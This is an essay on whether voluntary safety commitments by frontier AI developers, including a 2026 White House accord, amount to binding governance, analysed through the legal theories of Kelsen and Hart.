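# Whether voluntary safety standards for AI developers amount to binding governance

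## What the commitments are and what "binding" can mean

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Since 2023 most of them have made public promises about safety that no law required. One of the latest is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies endorse internal safety controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

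Trump told reporters that the accord would be "morally binding", according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. He also compared it to "a constitution", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. But a commentary in the National Law Review pointed out that the accord imposes no penalties, creates no federal requirement and gives no agency the job of supervising the companies. A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US government committee that screens foreign investment for security risks, likewise said in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nothing in the text legally compels a signatory to change what it does.

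Both descriptions can be true, because Trump was referring to the force of a promise and the commentators were referring to statutes and penalties. "Binding" can mean either, so the question of whether voluntary safety standards for AI amount to binding governance is ambiguous in the same way.

### The commitments

Most of the argument concerns five sets of commitments.

- In July 2023 the Biden White House announced safety pledges from seven leading AI companies, among them a pledge to put models through internal and external security testing before release. More companies joined that September.
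- In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each undertook to publish a policy naming the level of severe risk it would not tolerate and the steps it would take to stay below that level.
- A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example, and Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, listed others from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42.
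- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from 2025, gives companies an optional way of showing that they meet duties they have under the EU's AI Act whether they sign or not. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *The Week in AI Governance*, listed Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral among the companies committing to it, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter and Meta refused.
- The White House accord came in September 2026, and by December the signatories had agreed with the administration on dates for the first steps, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

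### Four senses of "binding"

A norm is a standard for what someone ought to do, may do or has the power to do. "Test the model before release", "the auditor may read the logs" and "the board can stop a launch" are all norms, no matter who issued them. A sanction is a harm that a system of rules prescribes for a breach and designates certain people to impose. A regulator's fine is a sanction, but hostile headlines are not, even if they cost the company more, because no rule directs journalists to write them. Coercion is harm imposed against a person's will, by force if the person resists, as when bailiffs take the car of someone who will not pay a court debt.

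A legal order is a system of norms, some of which determine who may make, change and apply the others. People generally obey these norms, or officials apply them when people disobey. Theorists disagree about whether the definition should include coercion. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen included it, while the English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart explained legal obligation by rules that people accept and thought threats explained it poorly.

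The first sense of "binding" is moral. Someone who promises to help a friend move house owes it to her to turn up and wrongs her by not doing so, even if nobody else knows of the promise and she never complains.

A norm is socially binding when other people press for compliance and think they are entitled to. It can bind in this way without legal validity or an official sanction. For example, a person who pushes into a bus queue can expect a sharp word from strangers, who will feel they are in the right. In most places, though, no council enacted the rule and no official is responsible for punishing people who break it.

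A norm is legally valid, meaning that it belongs to a legal order, when somebody created it in the way that a higher norm of that order authorises. Suppose a town council, acting within its powers, once passed a by-law against ball games on the green and never repealed it. The by-law is still valid, even if nobody has heard of it. Suppose also that the council set no penalty and the neighbours like to see children playing football there. The by-law is then valid even though nobody presses anyone to follow it and nobody may punish a breach.

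Parking rules backed by tickets are an everyday example of norms enforceable by sanction. They are also valid law, but a norm can carry a sanction without being valid law. A gang running a protection racket may require shopkeepers to pay every Friday and assign members to break the windows of those who don't. No legal order authorised this rule, so it is not valid law, and it lacks social acceptance because no one else on the street would reproach a shopkeeper for refusing to pay.

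There is some doubt whether the companies promised anything in the accord. The former CFIUS negotiator complained that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of checks, wording that a government lawyer would strike out of an enforceable agreement. But the closing lines, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes, have each company "committed to doing this", and that is how people ordinarily make promises. On balance, Trump's phrase "morally binding" seems defensible if he meant it literally. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* instead interprets it as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure, which is the social sense of "binding" rather than the moral one. The difference matters in practice because a promise would still hold after the public lost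 interest in AI safety, when that pressure would be gone.

Legal validity is easier to judge. A president's signature can create valid legal norms if he uses the right form, but the accord is neither a statute nor an executive order, so it gives the companies no legal instruction about safety. Trump did issue two executive orders the same day, 29 September, one of which directs the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). As for sanctions, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the White House had announced no mechanism for enforcing the commitments.

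### Three senses of "voluntary"

"Voluntary" also has several meanings. A party may be free to join an arrangement, to leave it, or to break it without penalty while remaining in it. A New Year's resolution is voluntary in all three ways. A tennis club member is free to join and resign, but the club can suspend her for breaking its rules while she belongs. A contract is voluntary only in that nobody has to sign it. After signing, a party cannot leave unless the terms or the other side allow it, and a court can make it pay damages if it breaks the contract. Contracts bind even though signing them is optional, so calling an AI commitment "voluntary" does little by itself to show whether it is binding.

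Furchtgott-Roth and Arner, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, question whether companies joined the 2023 White House agreement freely. They argue that it was "voluntary" in the way that unlucky soldiers volunteer for dangerous missions, since the administration may have offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that hesitated. They present this as a fair assumption and name no company that received a threat, so it is better read as a reminder of how governments bargain than as evidence of what happened in 2023.

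Companies' freedom to abandon a commitment is much better documented. After employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford recounts that Google removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. He argues that a company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time and for any reason, and that it faces few consequences unless governments and the public impose them.

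It may be illegal for a developer to break a promise that it has not withdrawn, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices. In July 2023, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, claimed that the agency could enforce the White House pledges. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner cite a newspaper report in which an unnamed FTC official said that departures from the pledges might count as deception. If that is correct, a developer can openly withdraw a promise but could face a penalty for quietly breaking one that it has left in place. This constraint is weaker than a contract in one respect, because a company that expects to break a promise can often change its published policy first.

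### Two opposed answers

One view is that such pledges are a working stage on the way to law. Wildeford makes the fullest argument for this view, though he also sets out the case against it. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their trade associations before American regulators wrote formal rules, and the rules drew on what the airlines had learned. In this model, developers first write their own policies. Governments then bring companies together around common goals, the practices that prove workable become industry norms, and legislatures finally make them compulsory for firms that lag behind. Waiting for this process gives a government some evidence that a rule can work before it imposes the rule on everyone, which matters when both the hazards and the safeguards of a technology are poorly understood.

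There are signs of movement in this direction. The accord's signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters "this is a start", according to Duball. Crowell & Moring report that several American states have begun to require transparency plans and incident reports, that Illinois requires safety audits, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the accord's principles. The National Law Review commentary suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as a regulation, since banks and public companies are already subject to the same sequence of internal controls, independent testing and board oversight.

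All this is evidence about where the commitments may lead, but it does not show that they bind now, any more than a bill binds before a legislature passes it. Defenders therefore have to rely on their other claim, that the pledges already carry consequences, and some of their examples support it better than others. Wildeford cites the political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. The US communications regulator fined the consultant $6 million under a 1991 statute on robocalls. The case shows that an old law can apply to new technology, but voluntary commitments played no part in it.

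His point about negligence is stronger. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what comparable companies do. Suppose most frontier developers run a certain test for a known danger, experts think the test is sensible, and one developer skips it and someone is harmed as a result. The injured party can cite the industry's practice as evidence of what reasonable care required. Companies that adopt a practice voluntarily may therefore help set a standard by which courts will judge all developers, including those that made no such commitment.

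The opposing view is that a promise without an enforcer governs nothing. Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service Is Not Governance at All* (2026) argues that where standards are optional and enforcement is scattered, competition pulls companies towards the least restrictive rules available. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Wildeford also accepts as a real problem. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to run a slow and expensive safety test. If the rival tests, skipping the test means reaching the market first, and if the rival skips it, testing means falling behind. Each does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it, although both would have preferred that both tested. A joint promise to test does not change those payoffs, but a fine larger than the gain from skipping would. The former CFIUS negotiator similarly objected that the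 accord does nothing to alter the companies' commercial incentives, and compared it with the standard that American law sets for CFIUS's own agreements with companies, which must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

Critics also doubt that there is time to follow aviation's route, in which the voluntary stage lasted decades. In 1911 a dam at Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed and killed 78 people, and the state responded by passing its first dam safety law. Wildeford uses the case to show that learning from failure requires survivors who have a chance to legislate. A voluntary stage as long as aviation's may be too slow for advanced AI if a failure could be far larger than a dam burst and if capabilities improve faster than legislatures act. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told AP that only legal liability, regulation and a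 change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

The two camps disagree partly about facts and partly about what counts as governing. A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment risks losing customers, being sued and provoking harsher regulation. If these consequences are severe enough, keeping the commitment is the profitable choice even without a designated enforcer, but neither camp has measured them against the gains from skipping a safety test. The critics' claim that governing requires an enforcer is false as a general rule, because a bus queue governs people well enough without one. But pushing into a queue saves only a minute or two and everyone at the stop can see who did it, while a frontier developer that skips a safety test may gain months on its rivals, and outsiders may never find out.

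## Kelsen: how norms without sanctions form part of a coercive order

Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) defined law as a coercive order, meaning a system of norms that provides for coercive acts as reactions to what people do. He thought that such an order also contains many norms with no sanction of their own. So even on Kelsen's theory, which seems the legal theory most favorable to critics of promises without an enforcer, the lack of a penalty in a particular text does not settle whether the text is law.

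Kelsen called his theory "pure" because he wanted to describe law without moralising about it or turning it into a branch of sociology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *The Pure Theory of Law*. He worked on the theory for decades and changed his mind on some points that matter here. The main texts are *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law* (1960) and *General Theory of Norms* (1979, published after his death).

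### How law differs from morality and religion

Law, morality and religion all forbid murder, so that prohibition does not distinguish them. All three also have consequences for offenders. Kelsen (1961), in *General Theory of Law and State*, pointed out that people who break almost any social norm meet with disapproval, which affects them much as a sanction does.

Law differs from morality and religion in who is supposed to react to a wrong, and how. Neighbours may shun a murderer, but no moral norm appoints particular neighbours to do it or sets how long they should continue. A religion may threaten him with punishment by a god. Kelsen thought that such threats probably work better than legal ones, at least on believers. A legal norm directs a particular person, such as a judge or a gaoler, to take the murderer's life, health, freedom or property against his will. Kelsen called this a socially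 organised sanction.

Organisation in this sense does not require a state. Kelsen thought blood revenge was the earliest organised sanction. When a member of another group killed a man, custom required the dead man's relatives to take revenge on the killer and his group. There were no police or judges, but a norm settled who should act, against whom and for what reason.

Some legal coercion is not a sanction. In *On Force, Effectiveness, and Law in Kelsen*, Rabanos (2025) gives the examples of confining people with contagious diseases and expropriating land in the public interest. Here the state takes liberty or property, by force if necessary, but not because the person did anything wrong.

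### Why the law does not force compliance

Kelsen thought that the coercion in law lies in the sanction, which applies only after someone has broken a rule, and not in making people follow the rule. Suppose a man steals a bicycle and a judge sends him to prison. Nobody forced him to comply with the rule against theft, which he had already broken by the time officials became involved. The legislature had attached a harm to theft in advance and directed an official to impose it. Kelsen therefore disagreed with the common description of law as rules that a state enforces, such as the English jurist Thomas Holland's definition of a law as a general rule of external action "enforced by a sovereign political authority".

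A defender of Holland could answer that the threat still compels most people because they fear prison. Kelsen called this "psychic compulsion", a wider sense of coercion than harm imposed against someone's will. He left it out of the definition of law for two reasons. First, moral and religious ideas, such as the fear of hell, also compel people this way, so it does not distinguish law from morality or religion. Second, nobody knew why people obey the law, because no one had studied the question scientifically. Kelsen suspected that motives are mixed. A man may pay his debts on time to improve his credit, a benefit that no legal norm promises him. A developer that keeps a safety promise to protect its reputation has a similar motive, whether or not the promise is backed by law.

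Eugen Ehrlich, one of the founders of the sociology of law, argued from the same kind of observation that coercion is not essential to law. Most people, he wrote, do their duty as parents, neighbours and employees without thinking of the courts, because they want to avoid quarrels or keep their jobs and customers. Kelsen accepted this but replied that his claim was about the content of legal norms, not people's motives. He added that, without coercion, Ehrlich could define law only as an ordering that gives each member of a group a position and duties. That definition would also cover a chess club. The reply is fair against Ehrlich, but it shows only that law needs some distinguishing mark, which might not be coercion.

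### The complete legal norm and its parts

In Kelsen's theory a complete legal norm has this form:

*If a person does X, an official ought to impose sanction Y.*

"Do not steal" guides potential thieves, while "if anyone steals, a court ought to imprison him" guides courts. *Efficacy as a Condition of Validity in Kelsen's General Theory of Norms* (Burazin, 2021) sets out Kelsen's last, more elaborate version of the norm for courts. If the competent court finds that someone has committed theft, it is to issue a norm for that case, such as "Maier is to go to prison", which another official then carries out. For Kelsen, an act is legally forbidden when it is the condition for a sanction against the person responsible, so the duty not to steal needs no separate statement.

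"Ought" here does not always express a duty. Kelsen noted that an official who may execute a sanction is not always legally required to do so. A traffic warden, for example, may have the power to issue a ticket but also the discretion to let the driver off.

Statutes rarely set out a complete norm in one place. One section may forbid something, another may set the penalty, and a different Act may establish the court. In the second edition of *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen therefore distinguished independent norms, which themselves provide for a sanction, from non-independent norms, which do not and have legal effect only in combination with norms that do. His non-independent norms include commands whose penalty is set out elsewhere, permissions such as the right of self-defence, repeals, grants of power to make or apply law, and definitions.

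Definitions are the clearest case. Suppose a town's by-law imposes a £60 fine on anyone who parks in a loading bay for more than ten minutes, and a separate clause defines "park" as leaving a vehicle stationary while nobody is loading or unloading it. A florist stops in the bay for twenty minutes and spends the whole time carrying flowers into a church. She owes nothing, but she would owe £60 if the council struck out the words about loading.

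The definition determines who has to pay the fine, although it contains no sanction and nobody can obey or disobey it. If the council repealed the penalty clause but kept the definition, the definition would have no legal effect. Together, the two clauses make one complete norm: if a vehicle stands in the bay for more than ten minutes while nobody is loading or unloading it, the warden may impose a fine of £60.

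### Validity and the basic norm

For Kelsen, a valid norm is one that exists as a norm and binds the people whose conduct it regulates. He argued that only another norm can explain why it binds them. If a father orders his daughter to go to school, the order alone does not imply that she ought to go. That follows only if children ought to obey their fathers. This applies David Hume's argument that premises about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be.

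In Kelsen's example, a bandit can take his victim's money but has no authority to demand it, so his command does not bind the victim. A tax inspector's demand is binding because a statute authorises it, and it would still be binding if she had no means of collecting the money.

A lawyer can trace an authorisation upwards. A prison officer may lock a man in a cell because a court ordered it. The court's order is valid because it follows a criminal statute, and the statute is valid because the legislature passed it as the constitution prescribes. The constitution may owe its validity to an earlier one, but eventually the lawyer reaches the first constitution, made by an assembly or a usurper whom no legal norm had authorised. Kelsen said that lawyers then presuppose that people ought to behave as the makers of the first constitution laid down. He called this presupposition the basic norm. Because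 he regarded law as a coercive order, he also stated the basic norm in terms of coercion, as the norm that coercive acts ought to take place only under the conditions and in the way that the constitution's makers, or the people they authorise, have determined.

The basic norm is an assumption that people make when they treat statutes and judgments as binding. Nobody enacted it, and people are free not to assume it. An anarchist, for example, may see statutes and judgments only as exercises of power. Kelsen remarked that such a person could still be a professor of law and describe the norms accurately by reasoning as though the assumption held.

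On Kelsen's account, people create law by making decisions. A person can deduce "help your neighbour when he is in need" from "love your neighbour" without anyone deciding anything, but nobody can deduce the speed limit from the constitution, because someone with authority has to choose it. A legal norm can therefore have any content, and it is valid because of how someone made it, not because it is a good idea. A definition or an appointment can meet this test of authorised creation just as a criminal prohibition can.

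The Israeli philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that a single chain of authority always identifies a single legal system. *The Pure Theory of Law* describes his example of an orderly secession, in which one state legally authorises the creation of another state's legal system. The norms of both then trace back to the same source, although they belong to different systems. This objection concerns the boundary between legal systems and does not refute the more modest idea that a norm belongs to a system when somebody made it with that system's authority.

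### "By and large" effective

A norm is efficacious when people obey it or when officials apply it to those who do not. Kelsen held that an individual norm can be valid without being efficacious. If a thief gets away, the rule against theft is still valid, and the judge still ought to punish him. But every norm in a legal order is valid only while the order as a whole is by and large efficacious.

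Kelsen's test case was revolution. If republicans overthrow a king and people generally follow the new government's norms, lawyers will treat the republic's constitution as valid in place of the king's. Many of the old statutes may survive word for word, but they now get their validity from the new constitution. If the revolution fails, the republicans' acts are treason under the old law.

Kelsen insisted that efficacy is a condition of a norm's validity, not the reason for it. Similarly, a concert ticket is valid because the theatre issued it, but it admits nobody if there is no concert. Kelsen also thought a norm would be pointless if people could not help doing what it required, because it would amount to telling them to do whatever they do.

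In *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen accepted the uncomfortable consequence that a legal order need not be just. A gang that merely robs travellers has not founded a legal order, but a gang that takes over a territory, drives out every rival authority and imposes a lasting system of coercion may have.

Kelsen also held that a single norm that stays ineffective for long enough loses its validity by desuetude, meaning that a contrary custom repeals it. The forgotten by-law against ball games on the green may have lapsed in this way. English courts, however, do not accept that an Act of Parliament lapses through disuse.

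It is harder to say when an individual norm counts as effective. On Burazin's reading of *General Theory of Norms*, a norm is effective if people always obey it, so that courts never need to apply it. It is also effective if officials by and large apply it when people break it, even if everyone does. But a norm that most people obey, and that officials hardly ever apply when someone breaks it, seems not to qualify, though Burazin says Kelsen was not explicit about this case. If this reading is right, Kelsen gave the conduct of officials more weight than most people's everyday idea of an effective rule does.

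The dependence on efficacy also creates a problem for the basic norm. Kelsen wanted to explain validity without reducing it to social facts, but the content of the basic norm depends on which constitution people actually follow. The Stanford entry concludes that he invited the reduction he had tried to avoid. H.L.A. Hart later accepted the reduction openly, arguing that the ultimate test of legal validity is a social rule.

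### From the order to the single norm

The argument that admits norms without sanctions to a coercive order has five steps.

1. An order is coercive if it provides for coercive acts as reactions to conduct.
2. It does so if some of its norms direct or authorise officials to impose sanctions.
3. Those norms need other norms to support them. Somebody must have the power to enact them, somebody must have the power to judge cases, and the words in them must have a settled meaning.
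4. The supporting norms belong to the order because their makers had authority under a higher norm, and they have legal effect because they help determine when, how and by whom sanctions may be imposed.
5. They can do this without providing for any sanction themselves.

It follows that an order can be coercive even if many of its norms are not. Inferring that each norm is coercive because the order is coercive is like inferring that a steering wheel can propel itself because a car can. The steering wheel is still part of the car because it is connected to the other parts and does a job there, unlike a steering wheel lying in a shed. Similarly, a safety promise on a company's website does not become part of a legal order merely because the country has courts and prisons. It needs the authority and legal effect described in the fourth step.

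The phrase "law is coercive" can express at least four different claims:

- Every norm states a sanction.
- Every duty has a sanction behind it somewhere in the order.
- The order contains sanctions and is by and large effective.
- People obey because they are afraid of the sanctions.

A coercive order is in force as long as it contains sanctions and is by and large effective. The sanctions make it coercive, and its norms are valid only if the order is effective.

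An order can be coercive without fear, for the reasons Kelsen gave against "psychic compulsion". Rabanos argues that fear nevertheless has a large role in Kelsen's theory, because a legal order stays effective mainly through the pressure that organised force exerts on people's minds. Kelsen's remark that law is efficacious when the idea of it gives people a motive for lawful conduct supports this reading. But he wrote elsewhere in the same book that efficacy strictly means only that people's conduct conforms to the legal order, and Burazin finds that motives are equally irrelevant in *General Theory of Norms*. Rabanos may well be right about why people obey, but an order whose subjects all complied out of public spirit would still be coercive if it provided for sanctions.

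The claim that every duty has a sanction behind it comes from Kelsen's definition of a legal duty, not from his definition of a coercive order, and he had to limit it. The sociologist N. S. Timasheff had argued that if every norm needs another norm to punish its breach, the series never ends. Since a legal order has a finite number of norms, some of them must lack sanctions. Kelsen replied by distinguishing norms that provide for a sanction from norms that have a further sanction behind them. For example, one norm provides that an official shall punish thieves, and a further norm provides that a second official shall punish the first if he fails to act. There may be no sanction for the second official's own failure to act, but the norm about him still provides for a sanction. This answers Timasheff's objection, but by Kelsen's definition a legal duty exists only where breach leads to a sanction,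 so the last official in the series has the power to punish but no legal duty to do so.

The remaining claim is that every norm states a sanction, which Kelsen appears to assert in the same passage. "All the norms of a legal order are coercive norms", he wrote in 1945. Much of the apparent conflict with the five-step argument is about how to count norms. On the 1945 view, the definition of "park" is only part of a longer norm that ends in a fine, while on the 1960 view it is a norm, though a non-independent one. In his last book, Kelsen moved back towards the earlier view. The florist's position is the same on either view. The 1945 sentence doesn't help a critic who wants to show that each printed provision must carry its own penalty, since Kelsen's complete norms combine many printed provisions.

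### The Highway Code

The definition of parking determines whether a sanction applies. The British Highway Code is less closely tied to sanctions. Some of its rules use "must" and restate duties from statutes, so breaking them is an offence. Others use "should" and are advice, such as the rule advising drivers on faster roads to leave at least a two-second gap behind the vehicle in front.

Under section 38(7) of the Road Traffic Act 1988, failing to observe a provision of the Highway Code does not of itself make a person liable to criminal proceedings. But any party to civil or criminal proceedings may rely on the failure as tending to establish or disprove liability.

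Suppose a driver follows half a second behind another car. If nothing happens and she is otherwise driving carefully, ignoring the Code's two-second rule is not in itself an offence. If the car in front brakes and she hits it, its owner can cite the rule to support a negligence claim, and a prosecutor can cite it to support a charge of careless driving. The court need not find against her, since she may have had a good reason for being so close. She can also cite the Code in her defence, for example if she had left the full gap and the other driver reversed into her.

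The advice has the authorised origin that Kelsen required, because Parliament passed the Act, which empowers the Secretary of State to revise the Code after laying proposed changes before Parliament. The advice is also connected to sanctions. A conviction for careless driving can lead to a fine, and a defendant who does not pay damages can eventually lose property to bailiffs. The two-second rule provides for neither sanction, but it can affect whether a court orders them.

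The advice itself seems to be a non-independent norm, because a minister issued it under statutory authority as a standard for drivers, and courts use it as a standard when they judge how someone drove. On another reading, only section 38(7) is a non-independent norm, and the advice is merely something the section allows courts to consider, like a skid mark. But a skid mark is only evidence of what happened, not a standard for judging it.

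Legal relevance alone does not make something law, though. Departing from an industry's ordinary practice can also count against a defendant in a negligence case, but only the two-second rule has authority that traces back to Parliament.

### Contracts as law-making

Private people can also make legal norms. Kelsen listed contracts and treaties among the ways of creating law, alongside legislation and the decisions of courts and administrators. A contract generally binds only the people who make it, whereas a statute usually binds many people who took no part in making it.

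Suppose that Ann agrees to paint Ben's house by Friday and Ben agrees to pay her £2,000. The legislature has laid down, or allowed the courts to lay down, a general norm that if two people make an agreement in the required way and one of them breaks it, a court that hears the other's claim ought to order compensation, and officials ought to seize property if the loser does not pay. Ann and Ben use the power this norm gives them to make a legal norm of their own, "Ann ought to paint the house by Friday." Their norm is non-independent because its sanction comes from the general norm.

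This explains why a contract binds although nobody had to sign it. Kelsen wrote that a command binds because of the conditions under which someone issues it, and the same holds for an agreement. Ann's wish to be bound is not enough. English law does not normally treat a promise to help a friend move house as a contract, because the friend gives nothing in return and neither of them intends to create legal relations. Such a promise may be as sincere as Ann's, but a higher norm gives legal effect only to hers.

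When a company makes a public promise about safety, Kelsen would ask whether any legal norm treats that kind of statement, made in that form and to that audience, as creating a duty.

### Hart's charge of distortion

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered the theory that every genuine law is a direction to officials to apply sanctions. Its appeal is that criminal prohibitions, definitions and the rules for making wills all become parts of norms with the same form. Hart thought the theory achieved this uniformity by distorting the law. Criminal law is primarily a set of standards for ordinary people, who are meant to find out what the rules require and follow them without an official present. Courts and punishments are there for when this fails. He compared the theory to rewriting the rules of a game as instructions to the umpire, which is possible but would hide how the players use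 the rules while they play. He made a similar complaint about how the theory treats rules that give people legal powers.

A Kelsenian can reply that the complete norm is meant to identify law, not to describe how citizens experience it. Kelsen agreed that the purpose of a sanction is to bring about the opposite of the conduct that triggers it. Rabanos notes that Kelsen, in his earlier work, also thought norms can work in two ways, as commands that ordinary people comply with and as authorisations that officials apply. The reply has some force, since a grammarian can analyse a sentence without claiming that speakers think in parts of speech. But Kelsen went further than the grammarian when he called the norm of conduct merely implicit in the norm about sanctions. He ranked the norm about sanctions above the norm of conduct, and Hart had good reasons for ranking them the other way round.

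Hart also pointed to the difference between a tax and a fine. In both cases an official is to take money from a person who has done something, such as earning a salary or parking in a loading bay, but only the driver has broken a rule. If laws are only directions to officials, this difference is hard to explain.

Kelsen's distinction between sanctions and other coercive acts does not answer Hart's objection that the theory cannot tell a fine from a tax. Kelsen held that a sanction must be a reaction to conduct the legal order treats as socially undesirable, but he also said that conduct is forbidden when it is the condition for a sanction, which makes the account circular. A Kelsenian might instead say that coercion begins only when officials seize property from someone who has not paid, so that an employee does wrong by withholding income tax and not by earning a salary. But then parking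 in a restricted bay is also lawful for anyone willing to pay the £60 fine. Prison terms raise this problem less sharply, because no one can choose to pay instead. Hart's objection therefore seems sound for money penalties, and it matters in practice because a large company may be quite happy to treat fines as a price.

The five-step argument still holds despite this. It requires that some norms provide for sanctions and that others support them, so a person can refuse to translate "do not steal" into an instruction to a judge and still accept that a coercive order contains norms without sanctions.

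### Whether sanction-norms can form a chain

Rodilla (2005), in *Dinamismo y coactividad*, argues that Kelsen's theory is inconsistent. Kelsen described law as a system in which norms authorise the creation of other norms, but he also held that every legal norm has the same form, which attaches a sanction to conduct. According to Rodilla, norms of this form cannot validate one another as the system requires, so they cannot make up the legal system Kelsen described.

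A constitutional provision that the legislature may make criminal laws gives those laws their validity but attaches no sanction to any conduct. Either the provision is a legal norm, and legal norms do not all have the same form, or it is not, and a punishment cannot be traced back to the constitution through legal norms alone. The basic norm raises the same problem. Rodilla observes that even the version of it that refers to coercion authorises coercive acts without attaching one to any particular conduct.

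A defender of the 1945 view could make the constitution part of the condition in the complete norm. The norm would then be that if a legislature acting under the constitution has made theft punishable, and a court finds that someone has stolen, the court ought to imprison him. This keeps the form of norms uniform, but a chain of validity needs a higher norm that authorises a lower one, and this approach leaves only one long norm.

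The objection is weaker for the step from statute to judgment. In Kelsen's last formulation, the court is to issue a norm for the individual case, so a norm about sanctions does authorise the creation of another norm. The step from constitution to statute still requires norms that confer power without stating a sanction. Kelsen has these if he keeps to his 1960 view and treats non-independent norms as norms in their own right. That completes the chain, but norms then no longer all share one form. Rodilla would presumably welcome this exchange, having said that there is no difficulty, properly understood, in law being both a coercive system and one that regulates its own creation. The argument about wholes and parts is unaffected because it never relied on uniformity.

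### Duties with no sanction at all

Sometimes a legislature commands something, but neither the statute containing the command nor any other law provides a sanction for a breach. India's constitution contains principles of social policy that no court may enforce, but it declares that the state has a duty to apply them in making laws. The by-law against ball games, for which the council set no penalty, is another example.

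When a provision seems to have no sanction, Kelsenians can first check whether another part of the law supplies one. An official who neglects a duty may face dismissal, or a court may award damages under another rule. If there is no sanction, the provision may still work as a non-independent norm. For instance, Indian courts have used the unenforceable Directive Principles in India's constitution to interpret other parts of the law, so the principles affect cases where sanctions are available.

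The principles would then count as law but impose no duties. In *General Theory of Law and State* Kelsen denied that the remaining norms were law. He acknowledged that legislatures enact commands without sanctions and that people call these law because a competent authority issued them. But he replied that statutes also contain material with no legal character, such as an expression of the nation's gratitude to a statesman, and that a norm is a legal norm only if it regulates conduct by providing for a coercive act. On this view, the council's ban on ball games is not law, even though the council followed the procedure for making law.

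The comparison with the vote of thanks is weak because an expression of gratitude does not require anyone to do anything, whereas the by-law does. Kelsen's main reason was that a definition of law which ignores coercion cannot distinguish law from other social norms. But that is a reason to require sanctions in the legal order as a whole, not in each norm. An order with courts, bailiffs and prisons is easy to tell apart from morality, even if one of its by-laws has no penalty. The by-law belongs to that order by Kelsen's own test, which is whether its creation was authorised.

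Kelsen could therefore have admitted duties without sanctions and kept his definition of law as a coercive order. But he would have had to give up his definition of a legal duty, under which a person has a duty only if the law attaches a sanction to its breach. He would then have needed another account of obligation, such as Hart's, in which obligation depends on rules that people accept.

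## Hart: obligation without threats, and what makes a legal system

H.L.A. Hart (1907–1992) argued in *The Concept of Law* that a person can have an obligation even if no sanction follows a breach. He was replying to John Austin, the nineteenth-century English jurist who defined laws as a sovereign's orders backed by threats. Hart still thought that a society of ordinary people needs sanctions, but his reasons had little to do with the meaning of "obligation".

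### Being obliged and having an obligation

Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* describes a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. The man pays. Hart pointed out that the man was obliged to hand over the money but had no obligation to do so.

"He was obliged to pay" is mainly about the man's beliefs and motives. He expected harm if he refused and paid to avoid it. The harm must be serious compared with what he would lose by complying, so a threat to pinch him would not count, and he must have reasonable grounds for thinking that the gunman would carry it out. The statement also normally implies that he did pay. Having an obligation depends on none of these things. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he stays at home, feels no pressure and is sure that nobody will catch him.

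Austin defined an obligation by the chance that disobedience would bring punishment or some other harm, regardless of what the person felt. Hart replied that this would make it a contradiction to say that a conscript has an obligation to report but has bribed the police and runs no risk. Yet people say such things and understand each other. Hart's more basic objection was that predictions leave out justification. When a court fines a speeding driver, her speeding is the court's reason for fining her, not just a sign that a fine is likely.

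Neither objection works against Kelsen's theory, because it holds that a judge ought to punish a thief even if the thief gets away. Hart instead objected that Kelsen's theory distorts the law.

Hart did treat sanctions as part of the background to statements of legal obligation. He thought there would be little point in telling people their legal obligations if courts generally stopped punishing anyone. He compared this to cricket, where people say "he is out" on the assumption that the players and the scorer will act accordingly, even though the statement is not a prediction.

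### When a rule imposes an obligation

The gunman and his victim share no rule that requires the victim to pay. A social rule differs from a shared habit because people treat the conduct as a standard, criticise those who depart from it and think the criticism is justified. Drinking tea at breakfast is only a habit, even if most people in a street do it, because nobody criticises the neighbour who drinks coffee.

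Not every social rule creates an obligation. Etiquette and grammar have rules, but it would be an exaggeration to say that someone has a duty to take off his hat. Hart thought that people speak of obligation when the social pressure behind a rule is serious. They usually also believe that the rule is necessary for social life, or for some part of it that they value highly, and recognise that following it may conflict with what the person who owes the duty wants. Rules against violence and rules about telling the truth and keeping promises have all three features.

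Serious pressure to follow a rule may consist only of disapproval or appeals to respect the rule, without force, and it may depend heavily on shame and guilt. Hart was inclined to call rules enforced this way part of a group's morality. Where physical sanctions are usual, he was inclined to call the rules a rudimentary form of law, even if no official imposes the sanctions.

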